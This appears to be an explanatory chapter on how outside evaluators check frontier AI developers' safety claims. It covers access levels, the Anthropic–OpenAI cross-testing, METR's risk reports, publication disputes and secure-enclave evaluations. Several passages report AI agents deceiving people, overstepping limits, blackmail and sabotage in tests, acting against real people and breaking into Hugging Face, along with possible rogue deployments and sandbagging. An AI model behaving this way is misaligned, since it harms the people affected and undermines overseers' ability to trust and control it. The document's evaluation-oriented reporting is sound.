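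Realistic tests can be risky. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its work in the autumn. Tighter access makes the tests safer, but it could also make a model look less capable than it would be for an attacker with unrestricted internet access.

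## How outside evaluators check a developer's results

METR could report three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had run the model itself and could read the transcripts. Someone who has only the developer's report cannot recalculate anything, so what an evaluator can confirm depends largely on what the developer hands over. Suppose a developer claims that its model does worse than cybersecurity apprentices on hacking tasks. An evaluator could check the claim in five ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

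| Route | What the developer supplies | What the evaluator can confirm | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a published test | Nothing beyond the published tasks and the public model | The reported score follows from the published setup | The choice of test, and that the public model is the one the developer tested |
| Testing an early checkpoint | A version from before release, sometimes with its safeguards off | What that version can do | That the released model behaves the same way |
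| Running its own test of the same claim | Access to the model | Whether the claim holds on tasks the developer did not choose | That the developer has no contrary results of its own |
| Reviewing the developer's records | Logs, internal results and answers from staff | Whether the developer did what it reported | That the records are complete |
| Working inside the company | Internal systems, code, training data and staff | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Anything outside the agreed scope |

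A careful independent test of a public model can still reveal more than a quick look at records that the company picked.

### Public models and early checkpoints

Outside evaluators can rerun a published test without the developer's permission. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, while its reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models came from partnerships with those companies. An evaluator working independently controls the timing and the write-up, but has only the access that customers have.

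Outside evaluators may be able to learn less about developers' systems in future. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, gives four reasons. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, and they may publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals. The final answer from a complex system of several models reveals little about how the system produced it. More capable models may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

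An evaluator needs an early checkpoint to find problems before release. OpenAI has arranged for outside teams to test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it gave them early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Several teams could also read the model's written reasoning, which they needed to look for sandbagging.

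A developer may change a model after an outside evaluator tests it. In May 2025 Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. This warning was useful to Anthropic, but readers could not assume that it applied to the released model. Apollo's later tests of OpenAI models used near-final checkpoints, and for GPT-5.5 a "representative final checkpoint", which makes the results easier to apply to the released models. An evaluator can also decline to draw a conclusion, as Apollo did in February 2026 when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

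Safeguards can change even later than the model. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release. The public does have only OpenAI's word that the fix works, but AISI's finding is independent evidence that skilled attackers could beat an earlier version of the safeguards.

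### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

An evaluator that brings its own tasks does not depend on the developer's choice of test. Some use their own benchmarks, such as SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI has also invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses, and to rate how much it would help a novice. These experts can draw on knowledge that no benchmark contains, but their ratings are weak evidence about novices. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, experts greatly overestimated novices' success.

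In the summer of 2025, the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models so that the tests could run.

Anthropic's main tool was an agent built on Claude. It started from 250 short instructions, acted as a user and invented any files or emails the scenario required. For the misuse scores, the researchers averaged about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations without access to the name of the model being tested, although a few models revealed their names.

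Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with harmful requests, often with no pretext. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and some encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. A second agent, which chose its own lines of questioning and ran 50 times on each model, found o3 no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse. The safety results for o3 therefore depended partly on which of Anthropic's tools was used.

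OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI also tried 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each, and the Claude models appeared slightly easier to fool than o3 and o4-mini. Staff then read many of the answers and concluded that the automated grader had caused most of the gap, because it often marked a tactful redirection as a failure and Claude redirected people more often than the other models did. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of grading error, which OpenAI found only because people checked the grades.

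Both companies also brought tests shaped by their own models:

- OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had devised to trip up particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, as one would expect when the attacks were aimed at something else.
- Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had been designed around Claude's known faults. It had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini, so the resulting rates of 9% and 1% are not comparable with those of the other models.
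- Anthropic's harness described tools in plain text, a format that suited Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of all transcripts.

In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to their own infrastructure, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. If OpenAI had cited this test as evidence that o3 was incapable of sabotage, its argument would have relied partly on a competitor's unsuitable software.

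Both companies warned against using the numbers to rank models. The exercise is better evidence that certain behaviours exist, because a model that helps plan an attack has shown that behaviour even if the test harness was awkward. It also shows the value of a tester with no stake in the developer's success, though each company had a stake in its own success. Both said their newer models had improved on the faults found, and the evidence for that came from their own tests.

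### Reviewing the developer's records

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach a dangerous level of ability in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large AI companies can run that test, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers its method and results. The reviewers spent several weeks recommending improvements, and OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The reviewers could confirm that the method was sound, but not that a better-funded attacker would fail.

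The reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports by METR belong to the same category.

A reviewer who cannot check everything can rerun a sample. Suppose a developer reports 50 internal tests and has misreported three of them. If the reviewer picks 10 at random and reruns them, the chance of missing all three is

(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 50%

If three of a developer's 50 listed results can't be reproduced, a reviewer who reruns 25 of the 50 at random has a 12% chance of missing all three. Rerunning 31 lowers that chance to just under 5%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses the sample and that the list is complete. If the developer leaves its three worst results off the list, rerunning the others won't reveal them.

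Incomplete records were a problem for outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR (2026) says it did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before publication and did not try to confirm it.

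### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combines testing with records from four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR assessed the situation inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March, regardless of product release dates, because a model can cause harm inside a company before customers use it.

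METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For means, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. For motive, it studied publicly reported incidents, incidents that companies reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

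METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

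The evidence about means is the strongest, because METR ran many of the tests itself. Other parts of the argument depend more on the companies. For instance, METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had already had to revise a similar assurance about Opus 4, and a company can also create training pressure toward legible-looking reasoning unintentionally.

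The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still limit it in several ways:

- **Leaving.** A company could withdraw without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- **Redacting.** A company could remove or anonymise any of its non-public information. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
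- **Commenting.** The companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR made minor corrections and additions in response, but was not asking for approval.

METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them.

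The most serious of these limits is the right to leave quietly. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. A company with more to hide would have more reason to leave, so the companies in the published results could look better than the full group that started. The redactions matter less if METR judged their relevance correctly, and its statement that nothing else important was missing is somewhat reassuring. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose and tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

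### Working inside the company

An evaluator working inside the company can find problems that were never documented. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each had one researcher working at OpenAI, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

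OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the researchers had no right to disclose independently that it had made redactions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but outsiders can confirm little of this themselves.

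METR's staff spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, analysing internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

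Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including the analysis of what might slow progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's warning about the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that would help other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing, but it cautioned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, so an outsider with the full data might well have reached a different figure.

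### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two reviews can both count as "independent" when one took three weeks through a public interface and the other took a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
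|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an interface, written reasoning, filters they can switch off, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internal systems, samples of logs, full safety cases, incident records, interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
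| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts do not know |

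A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

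At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, by comparing statistical patterns in both models' outputs. Every audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. In the cyber example, an AAL-1 auditor could report that it had found no sign in three weeks of testing that the model outperformed apprentices. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had rerun a sample of the developer's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules.

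The real cases do not fit neatly into the levels. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they had less information than AAL-1 calls for, because neither reviewed the other's internal documents. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies, more than AAL-1 requires, but it assessed four in a single month. At Anthropic, METR had the time and depth of access that AAL-2 describes, but only to answer one question about the pace of research. A level can therefore mislead unless the auditor also states the scope.

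The levels also describe the auditor's confidence, which may be much higher than the public's. An evaluator could complete an AAL-2 audit and then publish a report so heavily redacted that nobody else could check it.

Independence is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund AAL-3 audits. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and free usage. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Refusing money removes one form of pressure, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. Several contributors to the Brundage proposal work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would carry out audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, although the table is useful whatever their motives.

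### What companies do with the findings

An outside check improves safety only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence that anyone does. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard.

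Of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly said the finding had prompted it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded, so the 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then corrected. But for most of the serious findings, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer fixed the fault or neglected it. A developer could solve this by treating each outside finding as a defeater in its safety case and recording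 its response, much as OpenAI did with the recommendations on gpt-oss. Someone would still have to check that the fix worked.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed written approval before publishing their work, and anything they learned from using an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and several groups did publish reports under these terms. But the wording could let a company block an unwelcome result about an unreleased model.

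In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in which evaluators asked for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed with President Trump late that month, included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work.

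Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one company could take its secrets to another. Their ideas included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

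Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

An evaluator that leaked a company's trade secrets would make other companies reluctant to give evaluators access. But information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and evidence about the model's risks. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood similarly stood by their findings in the Hugging Face investigation, but admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders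 in after an incident had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including checkpoints, source code and training data. Each has a different job:

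| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
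| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Under Apollo's published rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

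Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can report this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds a log that proves it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo has no independent proof, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and faulty memory, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of true information that left no written trace, which is the kind of evidence interviews are most useful for gathering.

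OpenAI presents the terms as a balance between deep access, security and the independence of the assessors, and describes the agreements as a first phase. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Three former OpenAI safety researchers argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

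### Apollo and OpenAI disagree about scope

The dispute became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised because it treated the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. That part is reinforcement learning, according to Infobae, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo could not credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis.

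Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

Apollo has agreed to assess four claims, and a narrow scope would affect them differently:

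1. **Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.** Records of one reinforcement learning run could support only part of this claim, because bad tendencies can also come from earlier or later stages of training.
2. **Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.** Apollo could check this with access to the finished model, whatever it knew about training.
3. **Models have not attempted it during internal use.** This requires records of how OpenAI's staff use the models, which a training run does not contain.
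4. **OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.** Training transcripts would help, but a model may reason differently in real work.

If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could say little about the third claim and could not fully support the first, but if Chen's is, the monitors and further requests might fill some of the gaps. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in a memo that the access falls short of what OpenAI announced, and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Under the published rules, Apollo could at least say so and explain which questions it could not assess. As of early December, the talks were continuing and Apollo's report had no publication date.

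## Checking results that cannot be published

The secrecy that frustrates outside evaluators can protect a company's business, the public, or the test itself. A question that measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon may describe part of the weapon. A hacking task that works against real software also gives instructions for an attack. Developers and evaluators therefore need ways to check a result without publishing everything that produced it.

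### What each side has to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty as a "mutual privacy problem". It arises when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private:

developer's secrets ∩ evaluator's needs ≠ ∅, and evaluator's secrets ∩ developer's needs ≠ ∅

In a hacking test, the developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights. An evaluator who could inspect them could test the model more thoroughly, but anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. The evaluator's main secret is its questions. The developer doesn't directly need to read them, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the test.

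At present, evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to record them, but the evaluator may be unable to verify this. Any questions recorded, even by accident, could contaminate the next model's training data. When the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

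Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and changed the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer could cheat without such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system. It could give the evaluator a different version from the one it sells.

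Evaluators have little power to insist on better terms while testing is voluntary. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can walk away.

### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to treat secrecy as a matter of degree. For each safety claim in their inventory, authors would place the evidence in one of three tiers:

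| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk of misuse or of security, privacy or legal problems | Prompts, code, scoring rules and version identifiers, with enough instructions to rerun the test | Any conclusion that the results justify |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a review panel or approved auditors, and a public summary with reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
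| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why nobody outside can see the evidence | Background only |

Authors can keep a restricted claim in a paper, but they have to weaken it to fit what others can check. They cannot use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. In the invented Frontier-7B paper, the weapons test is in the controlled tier and the refusal test is in the public tier. The 90 days of monitoring are restricted, so the paper could offer them only as context.

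Suppose the developer in the cyber example refuses to show its 40 hacking tasks to anyone. It could still report that it ran a private test and that the model solved 12 tasks, but it could not use this to justify releasing the model. This seems right, because a good reason for secrecy does not give the reader any more evidence. But the rule is most restrictive for the most dangerous subjects. Vishwarupe and colleagues' example of restricted evidence is a live test of whether a model helps people make weapons. A developer with an honest and reassuring result from such a test could not use it to justify release unless it found reviewers with the right clearance, perhaps at a government institute, which would move the claim into the controlled tier.

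Because authors might also choose a secretive tier for convenience, reviewers could challenge the choice, ask for changes, downgrade the claim or, if the authors had acted in bad faith, reject the paper. Each accepted paper would carry the label "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim".

### Can a small panel do the work?

The controlled tier depends on a panel of five to seven people, who would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. One objection is that companies could capture the panel, since few people are qualified to sit on it and many of them have ties to the developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that they would admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, for three-year terms, and bar members from reviewing recent collaborators.

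Their detailed rules are looser, and also admit researchers from evaluation organisations such as METR if no single developer supplies most of the organisation's funding. A rule about funding would not address METR's most important dependence, which is on access to the models.

Reviewers could also leak what they see. Under the proposal, they would sign confidentiality agreements and work in a secure environment run by a host, such as a government institute. The host would log their access and forbid local copies. These measures make it hard to steal a file, but a reviewer could still leak a dangerous method from memory.

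To limit the workload, Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per conference and divide them among several hosts by subject. They estimate that each paper would take the whole panel 40 to 60 hours. The Frontier-7B weapons claim rests on 2,400 prompts. Reading them all in 60 hours would allow 90 seconds each and leave no time to examine the threshold or the testing software, so the panel would have to work from samples. Samples can be enough to expose a bad grader, but with so little time the panel would mostly be checking the developer's test, not trying a better one.

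Companies could also avoid the process by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic published its sabotage reports itself and METR reviewed them without any conference. But the tiers do not depend on a conference, and a company could use them to label the claims in its own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond more persuasively to the complaint that strict rules would deter industry, arguing that readers learn something about a claim if a company cannot show its evidence even in confidence.

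### How a private evaluation works

A confidential panel protects secrets by choosing carefully who sees them. Another approach is to run the test in a secure enclave, where neither side can see the other's secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a chip can show which software an enclave has loaded. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint, or hash, of each layer of software that loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The chip then signs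 the fingerprints to produce a report called an attestation.

Someone who builds the same software from its public source code should get the same fingerprints. If they match those in the attestation, that person knows which program the enclave is running. A test then takes six steps:

1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. They can swap fake versions in the same format, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
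2. **Launch.** One side rents a machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks the fingerprints. It includes a random number in its request so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. **Upload.** The developer encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions, and each sends them to the enclave. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which assures each side that its encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.
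5. **Approval.** Each side reviews the other's code. An owner may black out the parts that contain trade secrets, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. **Run.** Once both sides approve, the enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them. The enclave then shuts down and its memory keys disappear.

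The evaluator sees the model's answers but not its weights. The developer learns what the scoring code does, apart from any blacked-out parts, and whatever results the two sides agreed to share. This gives the developer much of the assurance it needs without revealing the questions, because it can approve the limits of the test in advance.

The guarantee fails if the chip manufacturer's keys leak or if any layer of the software has a serious flaw, even without the collusion between the manufacturer and the cloud company that Trask and colleagues argue would be needed to break it. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's lowest-level software. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves, for example through side channels, which are unintended clues such as the time a computation takes.

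The attestation covers the software that loads at the start, but the weights load afterwards. If the evaluator wants to recognise the same model later, the approved code also has to record a fingerprint of the weights.

### The AVERI and Google pilot

In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Miles Brundage, lead author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, runs the institute. The test used questions that no model had processed before, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the testing organisation MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

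The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test, using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's account of the pilot, states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is therefore evidence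 about the method, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

In their technical report, Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts the evaluators used or what the tests cost. They put the extra computing at under 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia, not from the pilot. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. In an earlier trial, in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran the small public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, of which computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

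Trask and colleagues disclose three ways in which the 2026 pilot fell short of the design:

- **Hidden code.** Google could not rebuild its model from open-source parts within the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **An operating system that outsiders cannot rebuild.** Its source code is public, but each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy and compare fingerprints.
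- **Google's place in the checking.** The evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

An enclave is designed to keep out the company that owns the machine, so running the test in Google's cloud was not in itself a flaw. But the guarantee depends on that company being unable to cheat without the chip manufacturer's help. Google owned the model and the cloud, vouched for the attestation and supplied code that AVERI could not read, so it may have had other ways to cheat. There is no sign that Google tried to see the prompts. The pilot protected well against accidents, such as a server log ending up in training data, but its protection against a determined developer was weaker than Google's description suggests.

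The Flash-Lite test was also an easy case. The model was about a year old and fitted on one chip, while the largest models need many. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. The questions were fixed prompts with written answers, whereas in many hacking tests a model needs tools and a simulated network to attack. Evaluators would have to put all of that inside the enclave, which works partly by blocking outgoing connections.

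Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because a model that tampered with its own test software would change the fingerprint and the machine would halt. But the chip takes the fingerprints as the software loads, so catching a tampering model would require repeated measurement during the test. They warn that an administrator who could log in might likewise change the code after the enclave had sent out its attestation.

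The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also pursuing the method. It signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### Zero-knowledge proofs and human reviewers

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one in an evaluation, the developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that would not match if the developer later swapped the weights. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof that the model with this fingerprint gave these answers to these questions. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

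The drawback is that the developer runs the test. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing proposals let the developer see the whole audit, so they protect the weights but not the evaluator's questions. The researchers knew of no work that could prove a developer was not recording the prompts. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

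Cryptography can also hide the correct answers to test questions on sensitive subjects. In *Hashmarks*, a protocol Bricman proposed in 2023, the evaluator publishes only a hash of each answer, and anyone can hash the model's reply to check whether the two hashes match. The protocol suits questions with one exact answer, and the developer still sees the questions.

| | Confidential reviewers | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
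|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Qualified people read the evidence and found that it supports the claim | Approved software ran on a genuine chip with the files that each side supplied | A model with a stated fingerprint gave these answers to these questions |
| Whom readers must trust | The reviewers and their host | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company and the writers of the software | The cryptography and the writers of the software |
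| Who sees the questions | The developer or evaluator that wrote them, and the reviewers | The evaluator | The evaluator and, in existing proposals, the developer |
| Whether it tests the quality of the questions | Yes, if the reviewers have time | No | No |

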